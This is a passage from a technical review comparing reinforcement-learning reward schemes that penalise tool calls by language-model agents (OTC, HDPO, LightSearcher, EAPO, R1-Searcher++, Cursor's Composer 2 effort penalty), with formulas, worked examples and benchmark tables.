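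Many tool calls also seem unnecessary. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge every call in 221 rollouts by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools. It marked 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

A tool call can also do harm if it returns something wrong or distracting. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, describe a model that got an error from a symbolic solver, then ran an irrelevant search and gave a wrong answer. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested for this effect on GSM8K, a set of basic arithmetic word problems. Access to a tool lowered the average accuracy of six frontier models from 93.2% to 86.4% on questions they usually answered correctly without tools, but raised it from 16.4% to 46.0% on questions they usually got wrong.

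The way Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions probably exaggerates both changes. They used the same tool-free scores to sort the questions and as the baseline for the scores with tools, so questions with lucky tool-free attempts were more likely to count as easy. Harmful calls also can't easily explain the whole drop on the easy questions. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on them but averaged only 0.10 calls per question, so nearly half of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

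The most contested reason to charge for tool calls is that tools displace the model's own reasoning. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this cognitive offloading. It argues that a model that can always search never has to develop its own abilities, and that minimising tool calls maximises internal reasoning. The evidence is mainly indirect. It consists of examples of individual answers and the finding that larger models stayed accurate as they made fewer calls. The abstract of the conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, is more cautious, saying only that heavy tool use "may also shift reliance" towards tools.

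Fang and Sun tested the claim more directly. They trained one model with a charge for calls on easier questions and another without a charge, then tested both with all tool calls blocked. The model trained with the charge scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024. It had evidently practised solving problems unaided, while the other had learned to rely on a code interpreter. But a model that relies on a tool has not necessarily lost any ability it had before. Showing that tools hold reasoning back would require a third model with the same training but no tools.

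In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the strongest agents thought longer and made fewer calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. This fits the idea of cognitive offloading, but stronger models may need less help.

### Prices, allowances and multipliers

The simplest charge is a fixed price for each call. A second option is to charge only for calls above an allowance. The efficiency term that Abdelaziz and colleagues added to their coverage reward has this form:

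$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; m - B)}{B}$$

Here $m$ is the number of calls, $B$ is the allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A task with four reference calls has an allowance of six. Dividing by $B$ reduces the penalty for each excess call on longer tasks. The allowance counts calls rather than steps, so when an agent correctly makes three calls in one step, two of them are not treated as excess.

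OTC (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a number between 0 and 1. Their version for PPO uses

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where a larger constant $c$ makes the charge more lenient. They set $c$ to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 in their search experiments. The version for GRPO uses this formula only if the model has at some point answered the question correctly without any calls. For other questions it uses the best-known count $n$, the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question so far. The multiplier then simplifies to $\sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n}\right)$, which equals 1 when $m = n$.

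The table gives the total reward for a correct answer after 0 to 4 calls, and for a wrong answer after 4 calls.

| Charge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Wrong, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per call | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 per call above an allowance of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| OTC, $c=4$, best-known count 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| OTC, best-known count 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0 |

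The last row has no value for zero calls because a correct answer without calls would lower the best-known count to zero. In the running example, the best-known count is one call, made by B, so B earns 1 and A earns 0.71. C and D earn 0 because their answers are wrong. The GRPO advantages are +1.31 for B, +0.64 for A, and −0.97 each for C and D.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) also tracks a best-known count, but uses it in a separate score, $\exp(-\alpha\,|m - n|)$, which falls by the same proportion with every extra call.

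For tasks with known sub-tasks, *ASTRA* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of sub-tasks solved and the number solved per call as the reward. For an agent that solves $s$ of $K$ sub-tasks in $m$ calls, this equals $2s/(K+m)$. Another call raises the expected reward if its chance of solving one more sub-task exceeds half the current reward. If the agent has solved nothing, its reward is zero, and another failed call doesn't lower it.

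Counting calls makes less sense when some cost far more than others. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that can run a web search or hand a problem to GPT-5. It reduces the reward for spending money and time, and only solved tasks earn any reward. It rescales both amounts within each batch of rollouts, so that the lowest scores 1 and the highest 0, and then weights them by the user's preferences. This rescaling has a drawback similar to that of group normalisation, because a one-cent spread in cost within one batch counts as much as a one-dollar spread in another.

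### When a call pays

Zeng and colleagues derive the same rule for a fixed price as the first section: a call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than it costs. If calls are free, even a gain of one in ten thousand is enough. Suppose the agent is right with probability $p_0$ from memory and $p_m$ after $m$ calls. With a price of $c$ per call, calling pays if

$$p_m - p_0 > c\,m$$

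A multiplier $g(m)$ applies only when the answer is correct, so the expected reward after $m$ calls is $p_m\,g(m)$. Calling then pays if

$$\frac{p_m}{p_0} > \frac{1}{g(m)}$$

A fixed penalty sets a minimum difference between the chances of success with and without the call, and a multiplier sets a minimum ratio. For OTC's first call, with a best-known count of zero, the ratio is 1/0.866, or about 1.155. A fixed penalty that applies only to correct answers also sets a minimum ratio, which is 1/0.9 for a penalty of 0.1. The table shows how high the chance of success must be after one call for the call to raise the expected reward.

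| Chance from memory | 0.1 per call | 0.1 per call, correct answers only | OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.577 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.924 |

OTC is strict on easy questions and very lenient on hard ones. If the agent is right more than 87% of the time from memory, even a call that guarantees the right answer lowers its expected reward. If it is right 80% of the time, calls must produce at least one extra correct answer for every 8 calls to be worth making. If it is right 1% of the time, one extra correct answer for every 650 calls is enough. With an ungated fixed penalty, the threshold is one for every 10 calls on all questions. A designer who pays the same for every search may therefore find that OTC lets the agent spend far too much on questions it will almost certainly get wrong.

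*Learning When to Use Tools*, a student experiment by Srinivasan, tested the fixed-penalty condition in a simple environment. It trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. Without tools, the network could solve tasks 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on their difficulty. The right tools raised each rate to about 100%. The table shows the average number of calls per task.

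| Price per call | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.5% |

As the penalty per call rises, the agent stops using tools first on easy tasks, where they help least, and last on hard ones. The condition also explains the intermediate values, such as the average of 0.71 calls measured on medium tasks at a penalty of 0.30. A third of the tasks need two calls, and the total penalty of 0.60 exceeds the gain of 0.50 on a medium task. The other two thirds need one call, which still raises the reward. The condition therefore predicts an average of 0.67 calls, close to the measured value.

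The tools in this environment worked perfectly from the start, but a language model has to learn to use tools. Until it does, calling them may not help, even without a penalty. In tests by Fang and Sun before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.9% of GSM8K questions correctly without tools and 17.3% with them. After training with tools and no penalty for calls, it answered 91.0% correctly with them. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) cautions that a strong penalty early in training may discourage exploration and leave a policy that avoids tools altogether.

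Zeng and colleagues added a penalty for tool calls after training their models on correctness alone. A wrong answer earned −1, and a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 per call. Before the penalty, a correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, so a first call increases the expected reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.026. Even with this small penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 5.1 rounds of calls to 1.7 on three mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that many of the calls had contributed little. Its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, entirely because of a drop from 40.0% to 35.8% on AIME 2024. Its accuracy on the other two benchmarks rose slightly. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and average accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

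### Why an added penalty rewards giving up

Suppose an agent can't answer a hard question from memory but succeeds 30% of the time after four calls. If a correct answer earns 1 and each call carries a penalty of 0.1, making the four calls earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average. An immediate wrong answer earns 0, so the agent does better by giving up.

Adding OTC's score to the correctness reward, instead of multiplying the two, also gives the model an incentive to give up. An immediate wrong answer would earn 0 for correctness and 1 for making no calls, a total of 1, while trying would earn 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on average. With multiplication, trying earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and giving up earns nothing. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that they tried the additive version and found it unstable because the model got higher rewards by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

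If avoiding four calls is really worth more than a 30% chance of a correct answer, the agent is right to give up on that question. But giving up is a poor decision for training, because with practice the agent's 30% might have become 60%. An additive penalty can even rank a success below a failure. At 0.1 per call, a correct answer after eleven calls earns −0.1, less than a wrong answer with no calls. Ye and colleagues therefore also multiply the reward by a penalty factor, so that every successful rollout scores above every failed one, regardless of the number of calls.

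The multiplier protects against giving up only if wrong answers earn nothing. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that adds a reward for correct format and applies the multiplier to the sum. A well-formatted wrong answer then earns the full format reward after no calls but half of it after four, if the best-known count is zero. They consider this acceptable because they prefer a failure with few calls to one with many. But under GRPO, groups with only wrong answers then train the agent to search less, as they do with an ungated penalty.

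However, if the reward doesn't penalize tool calls in rollouts that end in wrong answers, many wasted calls can go unpenalized. When Ye and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on GAIA with a limit of 20 calls, 15.6% of its rollouts reached the limit, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. The rollouts that reached the limit accounted for 3.1 of the average of roughly 8.3 calls the model made per question.

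### What OTC achieved

Wang and colleagues compared OTC with two existing methods that train agents on correctness alone, Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code. Natural Questions consists of factual questions, and most HotpotQA questions require the agent to combine facts from two sources.

| Model and algorithm | Benchmark | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, OTC | Calls, no charge | Calls, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
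| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
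| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The best result came from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, which made 68% fewer calls on Natural Questions with almost no loss of accuracy. It was also more accurate than the model trained without a charge on all five other question-answering benchmarks, again with far fewer calls. The PPO version achieved this with the plain cosine, without using a best-known count.

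The models with and without a charge for tool calls had equal average scores on Natural Questions, but they got some different questions right. On 6.5% of the questions, only the model with the charge was correct, and on 6.9%, only the model without it was.

The smaller model lost more accuracy in exchange for making fewer tool calls. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions, 1.9 on HotpotQA, and some accuracy on four of the five other benchmarks. The losses on AIME are similar in size but much weaker evidence, because the drops from 23.3% to 20.0% and from 26.7% to 23.3% amount to one question each.

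In the search experiments, Wang and colleagues added the charge and also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only if it lacked some knowledge, which could have reduced the calls by itself. They left the prompt unchanged in the mathematics experiments, where the calls still fell by half or more. Training also seems sensitive to small changes. Doubling the whole reward does not affect which policy is best, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 35.4% and raised its calls from 1.04 to 1.57. The gains of 4 to 5 points under GRPO may therefore have little to do with the charge.

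Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC as a baseline for their own method, using newer Qwen3.5 models and a limit of 20 calls. On GAIA, OTC cut calls by 39% to 50% at all three model sizes, and the success rate rose slightly. On easier benchmarks that the models had not trained on, it cut too many calls. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 66.0% to 52.0% on 2Wiki and from 45.2% to 30.6% on HotpotQA, where its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question. Most of these questions need two facts, so the agent could drop few searches before it began to skip necessary ones.

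The 27-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling tools during training. After step 300 it averaged 0.01 calls per rollout, so Ye and colleagues had to evaluate an earlier checkpoint. Like the models that settled on nine-token answers, a model that never searches is unlikely to recover. The two smaller models kept calling tools, as did all three models trained with Ye and colleagues' own method, which compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many each task needs. That estimate stays fixed during training.

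### A lucky guess lowers the best-known count for good

The best-known count is the fewest tool calls in any correct rollout so far for a question, so it can fall but never rise. A single correct guess without tools sets it to zero permanently. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a correct guess is almost certain within a few attempts.

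Group normalisation limits the damage. If every correct rollout in a group makes three calls, lowering the best-known count reduces all their rewards by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. The guess still has an effect when correct rollouts make different numbers of calls. With a best-known count of 3, a fourth call increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than a factor of 1.026. After a lucky guess, that threshold rises to 1.176. Suppose a fourth search to verify the answer raises the success rate from 70% to 77%, a factor of 1.1. The reward favours that search before the lucky guess but not after it, even though the question is equally hard in both cases.

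The best-known count can also be too high. If the agent knows an answer but always searches twice before giving it, the best-known count is 2, and the agent earns the full reward despite two unnecessary searches. Fang and Sun argue that such biased estimates let redundant calls persist. They also object that OTC penalizes tool calls in the same way on hard and easy questions. Their own penalty depends on how often the model succeeds.

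Memorisation may make the problem worse. Ye and colleagues drew all their training tasks from a list of 300, so training probably repeated many of them. Each repetition is another chance for a guessed or remembered answer to set the count to zero, which may have contributed to the collapse of the largest model.

### Correct answers per call

Wang and colleagues judge their results partly by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls:

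$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tool calls}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, productivity on Natural Questions rose 215%, from 0.136 to 0.429. But productivity can also rise when the agent gets worse. It rose 51% for the 3-billion-parameter model that lost 4.8 points on the same benchmark. In the HotpotQA test by Ye and colleagues, it rose from 0.16 to 0.40 while the 4-billion-parameter model lost about a third of its correct answers. An agent that answers from memory and calls a tool once in a thousand questions would have a very high score, and the ratio is undefined for an agent that never calls a tool.

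A more informative figure is the accuracy lost per call saved, which shows how much avoiding a call must be worth to justify the loss. The 3-billion-parameter model gave 0.048 fewer correct answers per question and made 0.73 fewer calls, so the change is worthwhile only if avoiding a call is worth more than 0.066 of a correct answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, the threshold is 0.0013, so the change is worthwhile if avoiding a search has almost any value. For the HotpotQA result, the threshold is 0.069.

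Ye and colleagues instead multiply the success rate by the unused share of the 20-call limit. This score stays finite at zero calls, but it also implicitly trades success for fewer calls. On MuSiQue, another benchmark of multi-step questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.147 both before and after OTC training, although its success rate fell from 21.4% to 15.6%.

### The effort penalty in Composer 2

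Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March, describes a charge in a commercial product. Composer 2 is a programming agent that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Its reward includes a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The effort $x$ is a weighted sum of six quantities: the number of tokens in the model's thinking, in its tool calls, in the tools' output and in the final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Because the tools' output counts, a search that returns a whole file is penalized more than one that returns a single line. The constants $k$ and $q$ determine how quickly the penalty flattens as effort grows.

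With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundred-and-first adds 0.10. Cursor explains that people notice extra effort more on a task that takes a few calls than on one that takes hundreds. The aim is for the model to answer easy requests quickly and work longer on hard ones. However, late calls in a long rollout take more compute because the context is already large, so the penalty matches the user's patience more closely than the cost of running the model.

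The shape of the penalty also affects when a call is worth making. If every call carries the same penalty, the hundred-and-first must bring as much gain as the first to be worthwhile. Under Cursor's penalty it can bring much less, so the agent has less reason to abandon a long task partway through. The formula uses the length of the rollout as a rough substitute for the task's difficulty, so an agent that makes a hundred aimless calls on an easy task gets the same reduction in the penalty for its next call.

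Cursor adds this penalty to the reward instead of multiplying, so a quick failure can still score higher than a slow one. To avoid amplifying small differences, Cursor's training algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. This limits the effect when every attempt at a hard task fails, because the differences in penalty aren't scaled up.

Cursor cites parallel tool calls as an example of the efficient behaviour that its agent learned from such penalties. Running three searches in one turn instead of three still counts as three calls, but the user waits less. A penalty based only on the number of calls would give the agent no reason to do this.

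## Charging only for unnecessary calls

Penalizing every call also discourages calls the agent needs. OTC had this effect on HotpotQA for the smallest model that Ye and colleagues trained. Prompts that tell the model to avoid tools have the same drawback. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried such prompts in 18 environments that mix tasks requiring a tool with tasks that don't, and the prompts reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones.

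Whether a tool call is necessary depends on the model as well as the question. Abdelaziz and colleagues take their allowance from a reference solution, so it grows with the length of the task but is the same for weak and strong models. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, notes that one model may need a text-recognition tool where a stronger model can read the image directly. It therefore measures need before training, by checking whether the model rarely answers a question correctly without tools. The measurement then stays fixed, so it can become outdated as the model improves. The methods below instead estimate need during training, from the model's own rollouts.

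### Comparing correct answers with each other

If two rollouts answer the same question correctly and one makes fewer calls, the other's extra calls were probably unnecessary. Yan and colleagues build their method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), on this comparison. It computes one advantage for accuracy and another for efficiency. The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with ordinary group normalisation. The efficiency reward for a rollout with $T$ calls is

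$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T+1} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

HDPO normalises this reward only over the set $Q$ of correct rollouts in the group:

$$A_{\text{tool}} = \frac{R_{\text{tool}} - \mathrm{mean}_Q(R_{\text{tool}})}{\mathrm{std}_Q(R_{\text{tool}}) + \varepsilon}$$

Wrong rollouts get an efficiency advantage of zero, and so does every rollout if fewer than two are correct. The training loss is the accuracy loss plus 0.15 times the efficiency loss. This is the same as adding the advantages with those weights, except for the algorithm's limit on how far the policy can move.

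In the running example, A gets an efficiency reward of 0.25 and B gets 0.5, so their efficiency advantages are −1 and +1. The total advantages are +0.85 for A, +1.15 for B, and −1 each for C and D. If HDPO normalised over all four rollouts, the zero rewards for C and D would lower the mean, and A's efficiency advantage would be +0.30 despite its extra calls.

The weight also limits the update when every answer is correct. If four correct answers use 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls, the weighted advantages run from +0.25 to −0.14, whereas a combined GRPO reward with a fixed penalty per call gives +1.34 to −1.34. When every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero.

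Yan and colleagues argue that HDPO makes the model learn to be correct first and efficient later. The efficiency term has an effect only when at least two rollouts for a question are correct. With the 16 rollouts per question they used, the chance of this is 4% for a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 49% at a success rate of 10%, and 97% at 30%, so the term takes effect more often as the model improves. This shift was probably weaker in their own training, because they kept only questions that produced both successes and failures in eight trial attempts. Even a question with a success rate of one in eight gives at least two correct answers in 61% of groups of 16.

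Normalisation has a less welcome effect when exactly two rollouts are correct. They get efficiency advantages of −1 and +1 whether they differ by one call or by thirty. The same happens in larger groups if the correct rollouts use only two different numbers of calls. Suppose half the rollouts in a large group answer from memory and are right with probability $p_0$, while the other half make $m$ calls and are right with probability $p_m$. With an efficiency weight of $w$ and an average success rate of $\bar p$, HDPO favours calling if

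$$\frac{p_m - p_0}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}} > 2w\sqrt{p_0\,p_m}$$

At a weight of 0.15, calls have to raise the chance of success from 0.10 to about 0.11, from 0.50 to 0.58, or from 0.80 to 0.89. The first two thresholds are close to OTC's for a single call. But the condition does not depend on the number of calls, so HDPO's threshold is the same for one call as for thirty.

### The results for Metis

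Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Metis answers questions about images and can search the web or run Python code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. They report tool use of 98% under ordinary GRPO and 2% under HDPO. The table shows percentage accuracy on five benchmarks. The first three test perception of small details in high-resolution images, CharXiv tests reasoning about scientific charts, and MathVista tests mathematics with pictures.

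| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| GRPO, no charge | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

The gain at 0.15 is consistent across benchmarks but not large. V* Bench has 191 questions, so the rise from 88.7% to 91.1% amounts to about five more correct answers. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.20 to the agent calling tools too rarely. The table has no call counts to confirm this, and at 0.20 HDPO still beat GRPO on every benchmark except V* Bench.

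The main argument for HDPO is that a single combined reward cannot control tool use, because the variance in accuracy masks a mild penalty and a strong one suppresses useful calls. But the ablation compares HDPO only with GRPO without any penalty. Neither the appendix nor Yan and colleagues' code page includes a run with an ordinary combined penalty, which might have reduced tool use just as much.

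Yan and colleagues also discouraged needless calls through the data they used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They left out questions that the base model solved without tools in all eight attempts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro reject example rollouts with pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear. The system prompt also includes an instruction to minimise unnecessary tool use. All the trained models in the ablation used the same data, so the filtering doesn't explain the differences between them. It could explain part of Metis's lead over other agents. It could also explain part of Metis's largest gain over the base model, from 38.8% to 65.2% on WeMath, a benchmark the ablation does not cover.

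The 2% figure is also weak evidence that Metis calls tools only when they are needed. Tool calls on 2% of questions can add at most two percentage points to accuracy, so an agent that never called a tool would have done almost as well. Nearly all the questions must have been answerable without tools. Testing whether an agent calls tools selectively would require a benchmark on which a known share of the questions needs one.

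### A bonus that grows with the spread

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, also compare correct rollouts, but the size of their reward depends on how much the number of searches varies. A correct answer earns 1, and the correct rollout with the fewest searches earns a bonus of

$$\min(2\sigma^2,\; 2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the number of searches. If two correct rollouts differ by one search, the bonus is 0.5, and if they differ by two, it reaches the cap of 2. The training algorithm normalises over the whole batch and not within each group, so a larger bonus does lead to a larger update.

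In the running example, B earns 3 and A earns 1, so making two fewer searches adds twice as much reward as answering correctly. An agent that can guess the right answer 40% of the time would earn 1.2 on average by guessing, more than the 1 it would earn by searching and always answering correctly. Only rollouts with the minimum number of searches get the bonus, so a rollout with one extra search earns no more than a rollout with seven extra.

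Song and colleagues compared the trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with R1-Searcher, an earlier agent without the bonus. Across four benchmarks, searches fell from 2.30 to 1.61 per question, while the share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 52.9% to 55.2%. The bonus accounts for only part of the drop in searches. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, R1-Searcher made 2.17 searches per question, the new system without the bonus made 1.91, and the full system made 1.74. Another part of the system, meant to reduce the need for searches, rewrites retrieved documents as reasoning from memory and trains the model to reproduce that reasoning. Removing this part lowered judged accuracy on both benchmarks in the ablation but barely changed the number of searches.

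### The fewest calls that have worked so far

A group of rollouts may contain no efficient success to compare with. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, therefore keep a record for each question of the fewest searches $n$ that have produced a good answer at any point in training, much like OTC's best-known count. An answer counts as good if its F1 score is at least 0.8. The efficiency score for a rollout with $m$ searches is then

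$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\; m-n)} & \text{if } F_1 \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $0.5\,F_1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{tool}}$, or −1 if the format is wrong.

In the running example, the record is B's single call. B earns 1, A earns 0.61, and C and D earn 0. A completely correct answer always keeps at least half the reward, however many searches it took, whereas OTC's multiplier can shrink towards zero. But the first search above the record lowers the reward from 1 to 0.74, so it is worth making only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.36.

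Lan and colleagues compare LightSearcher with OTC in a chart and describe OTC as making fewer searches but losing accuracy as a result. Their ablation suggests that their own efficiency reward has a similar effect. LightSearcher's training prompts also include an example of a successful rollout and advice that a language model writes by comparing good and bad rollouts. The table shows the effects of the reward and these additions separately, using Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA.

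| Training | F1 | Judged correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 63.1% | 2.16 |
| Efficiency reward only | 49.3 | 58.1% | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 65.3% | 2.06 |
| Both | 54.1 | 64.2% | 1.62 |

On its own, the efficiency reward halved the number of searches and lowered judged accuracy by five points, a loss of 0.044 correct answers for each search saved. With the advice and the example added to the prompt, the loss was 0.025 per search saved. The rise in accuracy over GRPO came from these additions, not from the estimate of need.

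The agent may also search too little where it most needs to. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, LightSearcher averaged 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. ReSearch, a search agent trained without a penalty for searching, averaged 2.39 on questions it got wrong and 2.23 on those it got right. LightSearcher's reward never penalises a search in a rollout that ends in a wrong answer, so the model must have learned to search less on questions it could answer and then done the same on others. Brevity spread in the same way in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

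*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains agents to check scientific claims, uses the fewest calls among the correct rollouts in the current group as its baseline, so it doesn't need a permanent record. If no rollout is correct, it applies no penalty.

### Making the agent try without tools

An agent that nearly always calls tools produces little evidence of what it can do without them. If 2% of rollouts are tool-free, only 28% of groups of 16 will contain even one. *Learning When Not to Act* forces the comparison. In each group of 16, at least two rollouts have a prompt that forbids tools, and the software refuses to run any call they make. The method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), gives rollout $i$ with $c_i$ calls an efficiency factor of

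$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta\,(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout in the group and $\beta$ is 1. Tool-free rollouts always have a factor of 1. The method then softens the charge on difficult questions. It defines difficulty $d$ as the share of the group's rollouts that are wrong, and multiplies the original reward $R_i$ as follows:

$$\tilde{R}_i = \bigl[d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\bigr]\,R_i$$

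Half the rollouts in the running example are wrong, so $d$ is 0.5. B made the fewest calls of the correct rollouts, so its reward is 1. A made two more calls than B, so its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.57. The table compares the resulting advantages but omits a further step in which EAPO gives more weight to certain tokens.

| Method | A (correct, 3 calls) | B (correct, 1 call) | C (wrong, 0 calls) | D (wrong, 4 calls) |
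|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDPO | +0.85 | +1.15 | −1 | −1 |
| LightSearcher | +0.49 | +1.40 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| EAPO | +0.42 | +1.45 | −0.93 | −0.93 |

*Learning When Not to Act* criticises OTC for penalising tool calls equally on easy and hard questions but does not use it as a baseline. Compared with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 54.2 to 58.2 and reduced calls by 18%. All of the reduction was in search calls. On four question-answering benchmarks, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 and the average F1 score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5% and calls from 0.96 to 0.99.

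The efficiency factor seems to matter for search. Without it, the agent made 3.49 calls per HotpotQA question instead of 1.99, and its F1 score was 51.2 instead of 54.1.

The mathematics results fit less well with the aim of removing unnecessary calls. The untrained model solved 90.2% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems without tools, yet after EAPO training it still made 1.01 calls per problem, more than the 0.93 it made on the far harder AIME 2025. One possible reason is that the tool-free rollouts come from a prompt that forbids tools, so the model may learn to answer directly only when given that prompt. According to the paper, measuring tool overuse properly would require a dataset with questions ranging from easy to hard.

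EAPO's measure of difficulty is also flawed. It counts all rollouts, including those with tools, so a question looks easy if tools make it easy. Suppose 14 rollouts each find the answer with three searches, one tool-free rollout guesses it, and another tool-free rollout fails. Difficulty is then 1/16, and each search rollout gets a reward of 0.11, compared with 1 for the guess. If EAPO measured difficulty on the tool-free rollouts alone, each search rollout would get 0.52.

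### When a lucky guess counts as knowledge

All of these methods treat a correct answer with few calls as evidence that more calls were unnecessary. Song and colleagues give an example where this inference fails. Asked whether *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier* came to court first, the agent answers correctly from memory, dating *Miller* to 1968 and *Gates* to 1972. The Supreme Court decided *Miller* in 1973, so if the agent had corrected only that date, its answer would have been wrong. The reward still counts the rollout as a success without searching.

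To see what such a mistake costs, suppose C's guess in the running example had been right by luck.

| Method | A (correct, 3 calls) | B (correct, 1 call) | C (lucky guess) | D (wrong, 4 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDPO | +0.42 | +0.54 | +0.78 | −1.73 |
| LightSearcher | −0.05 | +0.45 | +1.17 | −1.56 |
| EAPO | −0.45 | +0.20 | +1.49 | −1.24 |

HDPO still reinforces both researched answers because its efficiency weight is small. EAPO discourages A even though it is correct, and LightSearcher slightly discourages it too.

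One lucky guess matters little if other guesses fail and lower the average reward for guessing, but on a yes-or-no question half of all guesses succeed. If three searches raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 85%, LightSearcher gives an average reward of 0.47 for searching and 0.50 for guessing once its record has fallen to zero. EAPO gives 0.30 for searching and 0.50 for guessing in a large group where half the rollouts search. Both methods therefore train the agent to guess. HDPO favours searching by a wide margin, with 0.75 on the left side of its condition and 0.20 on the right.

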